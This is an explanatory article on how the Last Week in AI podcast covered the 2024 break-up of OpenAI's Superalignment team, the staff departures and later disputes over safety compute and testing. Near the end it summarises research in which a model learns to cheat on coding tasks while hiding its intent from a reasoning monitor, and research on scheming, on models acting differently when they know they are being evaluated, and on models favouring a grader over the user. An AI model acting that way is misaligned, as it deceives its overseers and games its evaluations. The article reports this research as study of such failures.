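# Last Week in AI's coverage of the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team (2024)

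## The podcast, the Superalignment team and the departures of May 2024

Last Week in AI is a weekly podcast that summarises and discusses the past week's news about artificial intelligence. Its two hosts are Andrey Kurenkov, who finished a PhD at Stanford in 2023 and was working at a generative AI startup in May 2024, and Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, a national security company that works on the risks of AI. In May and June 2024 the show covered the end of the Superalignment team, a group at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned on 14 May. By the end of that week OpenAI had disbanded the team, and Leike had publicly accused the company of putting products ahead of safety.

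Harris, one of the podcast's two regular hosts, was away for both May episodes that covered these events. Daliana Liu, a former Amazon data scientist with her own podcast, replaced him on #167, *GPT-4o, Project Astra, Veo, OpenAI Departures, Interview with Andrey* (2024), released on 19 May. Gavin Purcell of the podcast AI for Humans replaced him on #168, *OpenAI vs Scar Jo + safety researchers, MS AI updates* (2024), released on 28 May. The show notes for #169, *Google's Search Errors, OpenAI news & DRAMA, new leaderboards* (2024), released on 2 June, list no hosts, though Kurenkov had told listeners the week before that Harris would be back. The notes for #170, *new Sora rival, OpenAI robotics, understanding GPT4, AGI by 2027?* (2024), released on 9 June, list both Kurenkov and Harris.

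The podcast's weekly schedule explains some of the gaps in #167. Kurenkov says in that episode that Google had announced a lot of products "yesterday". Google's event was on 14 May, so he and Liu probably recorded on the 15th, two days before Leike explained his resignation, and could discuss only the fact that he had left. In #168 Kurenkov describes 17 May as a week ago, and by then he had Leike's explanation and OpenAI's response.

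The podcast gave the story more time as it developed. According to the timestamps in the show notes, the departures took about four minutes of #167 and a little under eight of #168, both in the business section. In #169, the policy and safety section spent about 21 minutes on four OpenAI stories: a former board member's account of Sam Altman's removal as chief executive, Leike's new job, leaked documents about the company's exit terms, and a new safety committee. Quotations from the episode transcripts may contain errors, since the podcast's own website calls its transcript flawed and the machine transcripts misspell Leike as "Leakey".

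### What the Superalignment team was for

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. The team worked on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue the goals its developers and users intend. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet had a way to control it.

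Leike and Sutskever's argument started from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers were already using. In this method, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. That works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. They often could not do so with a system much smarter than they were, so Leike and Sutskever expected the method to fail for such systems, where failure would be most dangerous.

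The plan was to hand much of the research to AI. The team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of compute, the computing power for training models and running experiments, to multiply its work. First, though, someone had to align the automated researcher, and for that the plan had three parts:

- **A training signal for tasks too hard for people to judge.** AI systems would help people evaluate the output of other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks that people can supervise behaves on tasks that they can't.
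- **Validation.** Researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour, and also for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings.
- **A stress test.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its own techniques caught them.

The deadline was four years away, and Leike put it at mid-2027 when Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He and Sutskever conceded in the announcement that success was not guaranteed. They said that solving the problem would include producing evidence that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that they had solved it.

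Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, made the project his main research focus. Leike was already head of alignment, and members of his existing team joined the new one along with researchers from elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI also promised to put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" towards the problem of aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. The promise covered compute secured by July 2023 and did not automatically grow with later purchases, though people often shorten it to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The compute was promised to the problem rather than specifically to the new team, which OpenAI called its "chief basic research bet" while expecting many other teams to contribute. Whether the company kept the promise, even on this narrower reading, was later disputed.

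TIME (2024) described Superalignment as the most ambitious of three safety teams at OpenAI. Other staff worked on making current products such as ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. Closing Superalignment ended a dedicated effort on the long-range problem but left the other groups in place.

### From the board crisis to the resignations

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as board chairman. Sutskever, a board member, took part in the removal, then publicly apologised for it. Altman returned as chief executive within days, after Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, stepped in to negotiate.

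Sutskever was hardly seen in public afterwards. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, wrote for Fortune that the crisis had exposed a disagreement about safety on the board and among staff. Other safety staff had been leaving too. Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, also for Fortune, listed William Saunders, who left early in 2024; Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April and said he had lost confidence in the company; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Aschenbrenner was a listed contributor to the announcement of the Superalignment team, so the team had lost at least one early member before its leaders left.

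On Monday 13 May 2024, the day before the resignations, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, its biggest product news of the spring. The model could hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay and respond to what a camera showed it.

Sutskever announced his departure first. He called OpenAI's progress miraculous, said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide variety of tasks), and endorsed Altman, Brockman and his successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that he was leaving for a project that was personally meaningful to him. Leike announced his own departure within hours, writing only "I resigned."

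Hetzner read Sutskever's statement as suggesting that safety concerns were not the reason he left. That may be true, but a friendly farewell is weak evidence of motive, especially from someone who had tried to remove the chief executive six months earlier and then apologised for it. Leike's two words were even weaker evidence, and outsiders had little other information for three days.

### Leike's thread of 17 May

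On Friday 17 May Leike wrote in a thread on X that the previous day had been his last at OpenAI. He began with his team's achievements over about three years. His examples included InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback and a forerunner of ChatGPT, and work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one as a stand-in for people supervising superintelligence. He praised his colleagues and wrote that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because he saw an urgent need to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

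He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for this research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and they had reached a breaking point. This is the closest he came in the thread to stating why he resigned.

He wrote that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. The neglected subjects he named included security, monitoring, robustness against attack, alignment and effects on society. This list is much wider than his own team's remit, so he was asking for more than a bigger budget for Superalignment. He wrote that these problems were hard and that he was concerned the company was not on course to solve them.

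Leike then complained about resources. He said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and that the research was getting harder and harder to do. He gave no figures and did not mention the 20 percent promise, though TIME and others soon reported his complaint alongside it. Taken literally, his words describe an intermittent shortage over a few months, which is consistent with either a broken promise or one that OpenAI meant to honour later in the four years.

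In the line that made headlines, Leike criticized the company as a whole. He wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous and that OpenAI carried an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, but that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a backseat to shiny products" over the past years. He named no product or decision. "Over the past years" suggests a gradual, long-running problem, though the line was easy to read as a comment on GPT-4o, which had launched four days earlier.

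Leike's accusation about compute deserves more weight than his accusation about safety culture. He ran the team and had first-hand knowledge of its access to compute. His criticism of the entire company's safety culture was a judgement, informed by his experience as an executive there, but made after he had lost an argument about priorities.

He closed by writing that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI and had to become a company that put safety first. He told the staff to "feel the AGI", a slogan that Sutskever had made popular inside the company, and to act with the seriousness their work called for. He said he believed they could "ship" the necessary change in culture, using the industry's word for releasing a product, and that he was counting on them. He had evidently given up on changing the leaders' minds himself but still hoped that the employees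 could.

### How Altman and Brockman replied

Altman replied on X the same day. He thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and safety culture and said he was very sad to see him go. He agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, said it was committed to doing it, and promised a longer post.

Brockman published that post on 18 May, on behalf of them both. It opened with thanks to Leike and then set out OpenAI's record. The company had raised awareness of what AGI might bring, they wrote, and had called for international governance of it before such calls were popular. It had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely and had kept improving its monitoring for abuse since. They accepted that the future would be harder than the past and that safety work had to rise with the stakes of each new model. For this they pointed to the Preparedness Framework, the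 company's procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks. (OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).)

In the rest of the statement, Altman and Brockman said they expected AI systems to start taking actions on users' behalf. They thought making this safe would require an enormous amount of groundwork, including solutions to scalable oversight, one of the Superalignment team's research problems. They did not know when future systems would meet the company's safety bar, and said it was acceptable if meeting it delayed releases. They thought there was no proven way to reach AGI and that the company should learn from testing and from feedback on what it did.

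The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* called the statement lengthy but ultimately vague. That is a little harsh, since outsiders could later hold the company to its acceptance of delayed releases. But the description is fair when applied to Leike's most specific complaint, because the two men did not mention compute, the 20 percent promise or the disbanding of the team. They answered a charge of neglect by listing things OpenAI had done, and a company can do all of those things and still give one research group too few resources.

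Altman posted separately on 18 May about another dispute at the time, over the contracts that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign.

### Where the team and its work went

Bloomberg reported on 17 May, the day of Leike's thread, that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. The company planned to spread the remaining members across its wider research efforts and continue the work there. John Schulman, a co-founder who had led work on refining models after their initial training, became the scientific lead for alignment, and the chief scientist was no longer one of the leaders of that research.

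On 28 May Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, to work on much the same problems. Last Week in AI covered the move in #169. In August, Schulman joined Anthropic too. Sutskever's undisclosed project was a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which he announced with two co-founders on 19 June. It appeared four days later in the title of #171, *Apple Intelligence, Dream Machine, SSI Inc* (2024).

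## How the hosts and guests read the departures

The speakers on the two May episodes took a fairly relaxed view of the departures. Harris, the host who worries most about AI, gave his views in June, when the news was about an essay by a former member of the Superalignment team and an open letter from AI lab staff.

### #167: two resignations and few reasons

Kurenkov and Liu reached the resignations about half an hour into episode #167, after a long discussion of GPT-4o and Google's new products. The show's transcript has no speaker labels, but the person presenting the news is clearly Kurenkov. He recalled Sutskever's part in the November crisis and said that Sutskever never went back to work after it, although he was still an employee. The goodbyes on Twitter were friendly, and Kurenkov saw "no big drama" in them. Liu thought they sounded corporate.

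Leike's departure surprised Kurenkov more than Sutskever's. He introduced Leike as an author of one of OpenAI's early papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and thought the bare resignation message indicated "maybe some tensions". Nobody could have concluded much more from the two messages alone, but Leike soon confirmed the tensions in a thread.

As Liu remembered it, Altman had said in a podcast interview the week before that the November crisis came from a culture clash with board members from the nonprofit world. She thought the clash was "probably around AI safety". This was the only time in the segment that either speaker suggested safety as a cause, and Liu was guessing about the crisis, not the resignations. She also said OpenAI wasn't like a nonprofit anymore, which was true of how it behaved, though a nonprofit still legally controlled it.

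The rest of the segment was about Pachocki, the new chief scientist. Liu looked him up on LinkedIn and went through his career, from a computer science degree in Warsaw to a job as a research lead at OpenAI in 2017. Her interest in who became chief scientist is unsurprising, since she coaches data scientists on their careers and Kurenkov had introduced her as a guest with less of a background in AI.

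Kurenkov next reported that Anthropic had hired Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger as chief product officer. He commented that the AI companies were no longer just research labs and were now very commercial. So before Leike complained about commercialisation at OpenAI, Kurenkov already saw it as a trend across the industry, including at Anthropic, OpenAI's more safety-minded rival.

The podcast's sister newsletter reported the disbanding of the Superalignment team before the podcast did. The news was in the headline of issue #271 of Last Week in AI (2024), dated 20 May, a day after podcast episode #167 came out.

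### #168: "no exodus"

Kurenkov had much more information by episode #168. He told listeners that Leike had helped develop alignment techniques that basically everyone uses, then read out Leike's complaints about compute and "shiny products". In his summary, Altman and Brockman replied that they valued safety a lot and had been doing a lot for it. He gave his own opinion after digressing to discuss OpenAI's exit terms.

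He said there was "no exodus" and not many people were leaving, though the episode was enough of a "kerfuffle" that Altman had to respond. Kurenkov found it hard to judge from outside. It certainly sounded to him as if OpenAI had reduced its emphasis on research, but based on its publications, the company still seemed to be doing a lot of safety research.

Kurenkov, a trained researcher who reads many papers for the show every week, is well placed to make the argument about publications. Later in the same episode, discussing pledges by several AI companies at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, he told listeners that these were words and that they would have to see whether actions followed. Papers are at least a kind of action, but they appear months after the work, so a research group can lose its leaders and its compute and still publish well for a while.

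His remark about numbers is weaker. A handful of departures is small for OpenAI as a whole, but these two people ran the team, and the company closed it within days. Purcell also gave a different impression earlier in the episode. While criticising OpenAI for using a voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's, he said you would hope the company had people who could spot such mistakes, but maybe they were no longer there because a lot of people had been leaving.

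### Purcell's explanation: the fallout from November

Purcell began his explanation with the board crisis of November 2023, which he called the "Sliding Doors moment", after the film in which a woman's life splits into two versions. He said the resignations were the delayed fallout from the board's move against Altman.

Purcell thought OpenAI was an odd company from the start. Its founders wanted to push the technology as far as they could and also to be very careful about it, and few tech companies start with such a moral purpose. He suggested that Altman probably fought back when the board turned on him, and that resentment remained. He stressed that he wasn't calling Altman evil. Lingering anger that Altman wasn't taking the risks seriously enough might therefore have been behind Leike's complaint about compute.

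Purcell's reading has a lot in its favor. It explains why Sutskever, who had voted against Altman, and Leike, who ran a team with Sutskever, left within hours of each other. It also explains why they waited six months, since people rarely quit the day after losing a power struggle, and it does not require assuming that anyone was lying.

But he treated the explanation as a reason to worry less, and that doesn't follow. If the anger was about Altman not taking safety seriously, then the feud was a dispute about safety. A feud can also lead to a real shortage of compute, because a chief executive who has fallen out with a team's leaders has a motive to give them less. Leike wrote of a decline over years, which would have started well before November.

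Purcell then looked at the situation from Leike's position and said that if Leike believed this was the most important question of our time and he wasn't getting enough compute, "he should quit" and find a way to do the work somewhere else. This is hard to fault as advice to Leike, and on the day the episode came out he announced that he was joining Anthropic. But the advice has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have given him the compute. Purcell concluded that the departures felt more like the end of the November story than something to be "super concerned about".

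Purcell didn't know much about Leike. He wondered aloud whether Leike thought AI would kill everyone, then reasoned that the head of Superalignment must feel pretty strongly about it. He also stumbled over Leike's first name, partly because he had just been talking about Yann LeCun, the Meta scientist who thinks such fears are overblown. These gaps don't disqualify him as a commentator. He comes from television and late-night comedy, and describes his own podcast as less technical and more human-centred than Kurenkov's. He was good on motives and grudges but had less to offer on the purpose of the team's research.

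His other comments in #168 suggest that long-range risk was not one of his main concerns. Discussing AI bills in Colorado and California, he said the prospect of non-technical lawmakers in different states writing conflicting rules "almost worries me more" than alignment.

### Kurenkov's doubts about extinction

Kurenkov agreed with Purcell but said a real "safety person" would be much more concerned about this news. Purcell replied that Harris should have been there and would have had strong thoughts.

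Kurenkov described the Superalignment team's work as the research least tied to present-day AI and most concerned with future dangers, including extinction. He said the team's closure was bad news for anyone worried about extinction or weapons of mass destruction. He was "a little less concerned" himself and did not think it was necessarily a huge blow, because he believed OpenAI still had quite a big commitment to safety. He also said that the company had to become commercial and that its priorities had definitely shifted to some extent.

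At the end of #167, Kurenkov had explained why he was less concerned, when Liu interviewed him about his life and asked whether he was a doomer. He said that Harris, his regular co-host, was very concerned, even about AI exterminating humanity, while he himself was "very skeptical". He took some dangers seriously, including misinformation, scams and people withdrawing into romances with chatbots. But he doubted that there was a real pathway from AI to mass death, even if AI reached human level.

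The two hosts had already debated existential risk in Last Week in AI's *AI and Existential Risk* (2023), a special episode of more than two hours. They defined their terms, went through possible routes to extinction, argued for their positions and discussed whether people could control an AGI.

Kurenkov's calm about the closure rested largely on a view he already held about the danger, as he told listeners himself. People who agree about what happened inside the company can still differ over how much the loss of the team matters, because those who doubt that superintelligence could kill large numbers of people will find the loss less alarming than those who think it could.

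He wasn't dismissive of safety work in general. In #170 he read out a three-star review that asked only for less AI doom. He answered that the show did not get into doom that much, and that everyone should care about alignment and safety, even people who did not expect a catastrophe. His position is more moderate than "skeptical" suggests. It leaves open whether research meant for superintelligence might also be useful for ordinary models, a question he did not take up in #168. Scalable oversight, for example, would help wherever a model's work is too long or too specialised for a person to check.

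### Harris returns

When Harris introduced himself in #153 of Last Week in AI, he said his company's work had people thinking of AI as potentially "WMD like" or as a technology that could enable such weapons. In #168, with his co-host Harris absent, Kurenkov spoke of listeners who worried about extinction or WMDs, a description that more or less fit Harris too.

Harris was probably back for #169, since Kurenkov mentioned in the next episode that a listener had emailed to say they were glad Harris had returned. The show notes list running times but not the hosts' opinions. The longest OpenAI item, at nine and a half minutes, was about Helen Toner, one of the board members who had removed Altman. The item on Leike's move to Anthropic ran under three minutes, and the one on the board's new Safety and Security Committee ran about three and a half.

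Toner had just given her account of the firing. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, she said Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said executives had come to the board with accusations of "psychological abuse". Bret Taylor, the new chair, pointed to an extensive review by a board committee and a law firm, but Transformer did not consider this a rebuttal. If Toner is right about the safety processes, the November crisis was partly about safety, and Purcell's account of the resignations as its aftermath is much less reassuring.

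#170 has Harris's fullest comments. He and Kurenkov recorded it on a Saturday evening, after Harris had spent the week in Washington. Leike came up first in a discussion of an OpenAI paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking down a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The researchers had extracted 16 million such features from GPT-4. Harris noticed that Sutskever and Leike were both on the author list and had both left, and called the paper their "last salvo". He was excited that Leike would be doing some of this research at Anthropic. The observation also shows the weakness in judging OpenAI's commitment by its publications, since here was a prominent new safety paper from a team that no longer existed.

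Kurenkov thought that work like this paper was starting to challenge the common claim that nobody knows what goes on inside AI models. Harris agreed that it was promising but warned that the method was at an early stage and might not scale to larger models.

### Harris on Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former Superalignment researcher whom OpenAI had fired, published the roughly 160-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* that week. Kurenkov outlined its argument that AGI would arrive within a few years and superintelligence not long after, and that American labs would have to lock down their secrets in a race with China. He read some of the introduction aloud and called it "pretty dramatic", though he thought it probably represented what a lot of people in Aschenbrenner's line of work believed.

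Harris was far more enthusiastic. He called the essay one of the most cogent and sober assessments he had read, with small points one could quibble with. He gave several reasons:

- **Security.** Harris and his colleagues had investigated security at the leading labs and found "deep and profound problems". He said the labs could not withstand a determined attempt by a foreign state to steal their models. He thought it very likely that important intellectual property had already leaked.
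- **Timing.** AGI by 2027 or 2028 matched his understanding of what OpenAI itself expected. He added that OpenAI might easily be wrong, but that its record earned its opinion some weight.
- **Loose talk.** Researchers discussed valuable algorithmic ideas at parties and in coffee shops. Harris argued that such ideas could cut the cost of a future training run from a trillion dollars to a hundred billion, which would bring it within reach of more countries.

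He also found it credible, "based on what I know", that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner mostly for raising the alarm about security. Aschenbrenner told his side in a podcast interview, which thezvi laid out point by point in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo about the danger of espionage, and the company gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board after a serious security incident. When the company later fired him, it cited a leak. He had sent a planning document to outside researchers, with the confidential parts removed, he said. He also said he was told that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned. This is only Aschenbrenner's account, though OpenAI had not publicly answered it more than a week later.

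Harris had interviewed people inside the labs, so he had evidence that few other commentators had, but listeners could not check it because he declined to name particular labs. Aschenbrenner's conclusions were also very close to those that Harris's company was already promoting in Washington. Harris's praise for the essay is therefore less independent than praise from someone with no stake in the subject, though he could still be right, and he may well have started the company because he believed these conclusions.

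Kurenkov had expected people alarmed by the departures to be worried about extinction, but much of what Harris said about Aschenbrenner concerned theft, foreign states and the location of data centres. Someone could share all of those worries and still agree with Kurenkov that AI is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, a group of current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than they have to disclose. Until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks in question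 are not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with a person's vested financial benefits.
2. They will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
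3. They will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can also speak to the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. They will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Kurenkov summarised these demands mostly accurately, but he left out the condition in the last one, that other processes must have failed. Without it the demand sounds like a general licence to leak. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and would damage the trust that had let them talk openly about AGI risk for years. The condition addresses only part of his objection, because the signatories also wrote that staff should stay free to go public as long as no adequate anonymous process existed, and in their view none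 did.

The hosts gave different counts of the signatories. Kurenkov first said nine current and former OpenAI employees had signed, and Harris later said 11 people had. There were 13 signatories. Harris's figure is right for OpenAI alone, which accounted for seven former employees and four current ones. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously been at Anthropic. Six of the 13 were anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees, and Kurenkov took this as a sign that they feared a backlash.

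Harris said the complaints were "absolutely consistent" with what his company had heard from dozens of whistleblowers and worried researchers, some of whom had feared that their lab would retaliate against them for talking. If people who speak to an outside investigation of AI risk and people who sign a letter about it describe the same problems, the problems are probably not one person's grievance. But both groups are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many of those colleagues would say the same.

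Harris was scathing about OpenAI's reply. A spokeswoman had said that the company was proud of its record on safety, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would continue to engage with governments and civil society. He thought the company was retreating into a "very corporate defensive mode", unlike the unscripted Altman of earlier years, and expected "business as usual". The criticism is fair, since the statement as quoted addressed none of the four demands.

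OpenAI had announced an internal hotline for whistleblowers in March, about three days, Harris said, before his own company published a report on AI risk. He also argued that staff obviously had a low opinion of the hotline, since they were leaving and talking to *The New York Times* instead. But outsiders would not have heard about anyone who used the hotline and was satisfied with it. The letter suggests a simpler objection. Its signatories wanted a channel that reached regulators and an independent body, and an internal hotline could not give them that however well OpenAI ran it.

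Casey Newton, a technology journalist, was more critical of the signatories than either host. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he wrote that their charges felt thin. The only specific complaint he could find from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. He expected people to read their existing views on AI safety into the letter, much as Kurenkov had said of the team's closure. But he had also seen a similar pattern while reporting on Meta and Google, where executives hired idealists to build safeguards, lost interest as commercial pressure grew, and then eliminated the team in a reorganisation. That comparison makes Leike's complaint easier to believe,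 whatever one's view of extinction risk.

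## Was OpenAI giving safety research less weight?

Newton's comparison and Purcell's explanation imply different things about what OpenAI did next. If the resignations were mainly the end of a feud over Altman's removal, safety work should have continued at about the same level after Sutskever and Leike left. If Leike was right about the company's priorities, that work should have kept losing people and resources no matter who ran it.

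OpenAI said it was spreading safety work across its research groups. If so, separate safety teams would disappear even if safety research kept the same weight, so a list of closed teams can't settle whether it was given less. Compute, experienced staff, published research and time for testing are more informative.

### The promised compute

Kahn (2024) published the main evidence, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, on 21 May, a week before #168 came out. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told him that OpenAI never gave it close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the sources said executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president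 of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how the 20 percent was to be calculated, and one source said the company never gave the team a clear method. "Compute" can mean a number of chips or an amount of work done on them. If OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, the team should have had the full 20 percent roughly from the start. If it meant an amount of work to be used over four years, an even pace would be 5 percent a year, or a little over 4 percent by the time the team closed ten months in. The source also mentioned a schedule of 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

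The headline finding is weaker than it looks, because in May 2024 OpenAI would have been far below 20 percent even if it was exactly on schedule for 5 percent a year. The refused requests are better evidence, since a company that planned to give more later could have started with some spare chips. But the refusals are hard to interpret without knowing how often OpenAI refused other teams, which Kahn does not report. Chips were scarce, and probably every group wanted more.

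OpenAI could in principle still have kept its promise after closing the team, since it had promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and the four years run until July 2027. Outsiders cannot check whether it did. But the company could have answered Kahn with a single number, so its silence is weak evidence that it did not.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. They also said Sutskever had no access to the team's work after that and no role in directing it, contrary to some reports that he was still leading it remotely. Without him, the team had nobody with enough influence to win arguments over compute. This fits Purcell's theory of a delayed fallout well. The remaining source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which the feud can't explain.

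Even the five sources who blamed the aftermath of November described a team whose compute depended on one man's standing in the company. If OpenAI's leaders had treated the 20 percent of compute as a commitment, the team would not have needed an influential ally to get it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and may well have sided with Leike, and the article gets the date of Leike's resignation wrong. Still, the sources knew the team's work and agreed on the central point. They said the team managed to publish its paper on weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

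### Nearly half the researchers

Kurenkov's claim that there was "no exodus" was defensible about the company as a whole when he made it. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the months before Leike and Sutskever. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time of the board crisis, so eight people were roughly 1 percent of it. But eight departures are a lot in a field so small that the Superalignment team had only about 25 members left when OpenAI closed it.

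More people left over the summer. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), published on 26 August, reported Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. Those who had left included Schulman, whom OpenAI had put in charge of alignment research only in May. Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, had also left. Kokotajlo did not think they had coordinated, and described it as people "individually giving up".

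His estimate has limits. Kokotajlo had left in April and was a prominent critic of the company, and he decided who counted as an AGI safety researcher. He counted how many of an existing group remained, so his figure doesn't account for new recruits. He also acknowledged that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams that let them do similar work, and other staff were working on the safety of current models.

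OpenAI did not give Goldman a different figure, and its statement to her largely repeated its June answer to the Right to Warn letter. In October, Fortune (2024) again reported that around half of the safety-focused staff had left by August, but this looks like the same estimate, not a second count.

Even allowing for all this, a group that loses nearly half its members in well under a year has had an exodus.

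### The research continued

Kurenkov's other argument, that OpenAI was still publishing a lot of safety research, has held up better. Later in June 2024, after the sparse autoencoder paper that Harris called a "last salvo," OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), a paper on scalable oversight with Leike again as an author. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to find mistakes in computer code. On naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

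OpenAI's later papers are better evidence of what the company chose to do without him. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) taught models the text of the company's safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025), a weaker model read a stronger model's written reasoning and was good at catching it cheating on programming tasks. But when the researchers penalised the stronger model for thinking about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intentions. Baker had also worked on the weak-to-strong paper, so at least some of the old team's research interests survived inside the company.

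OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research, an outside group that studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the two tested OpenAI's training against scheming and examined how models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. They also found that, as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what a user asked for. OpenAI deserves some credit for helping to produce research that is unflattering to it.

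Leadership was less steady than the publication of papers. Schulman left after about three months. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems later in 2024. He oversaw work that included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, and left in July 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* identified Saachi Jain as his interim replacement and said the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, an executive in charge of both research and safety.

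OpenAI's emphasis probably changed as well. Kahn read Altman and Brockman's May 2024 statement as a move from theoretical work on controlling much more powerful models towards testing models already in development. The later papers mostly fit that description, though the two kinds of work overlap. Goldman pointed out that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the best methods for controlling existing models.

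Publications are also an imperfect measure because they may partly reflect what OpenAI was comfortable releasing. Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what was suitable to publish. If he was right, OpenAI could have published papers steadily while neglecting the more awkward questions.

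### Less time for testing

The evidence on safety testing favours Leike, because testing got shorter. Fortune's sources said OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. Almost a year later, the Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that some testers of a new model, o3, were getting less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Some tests also used earlier versions of models, not the ones OpenAI released. Last Week in AI covered the report in #207.

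OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that the earlier versions were practically the same as the released ones. Heidecke said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save a lot of time, so a shorter test is not necessarily worse, but automation helps less when an expert notices something odd and spends two weeks investigating it. Altman and Brockman had said it was acceptable to delay a release for safety, but testers with only a few days are less likely to find a reason to delay one.

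### One team after another

In October 2024 Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams. By then the company had created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that this team had also been disbanded by February 2026, when Achiam became "chief futurist". In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart. It would be the fourth if Mission Alignment counts, but that team's job was to promote the company's mission, not to do safety research.

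| Group | Its work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling superintelligence | Disbanded it in May 2024 and reassigned the staff |
| AGI Readiness | Studying the risks of AGI and how to reduce them | Disbanded it in late 2024 and reassigned the staff |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Created it in September 2024, disbanded it by February 2026 and moved its seven staff |
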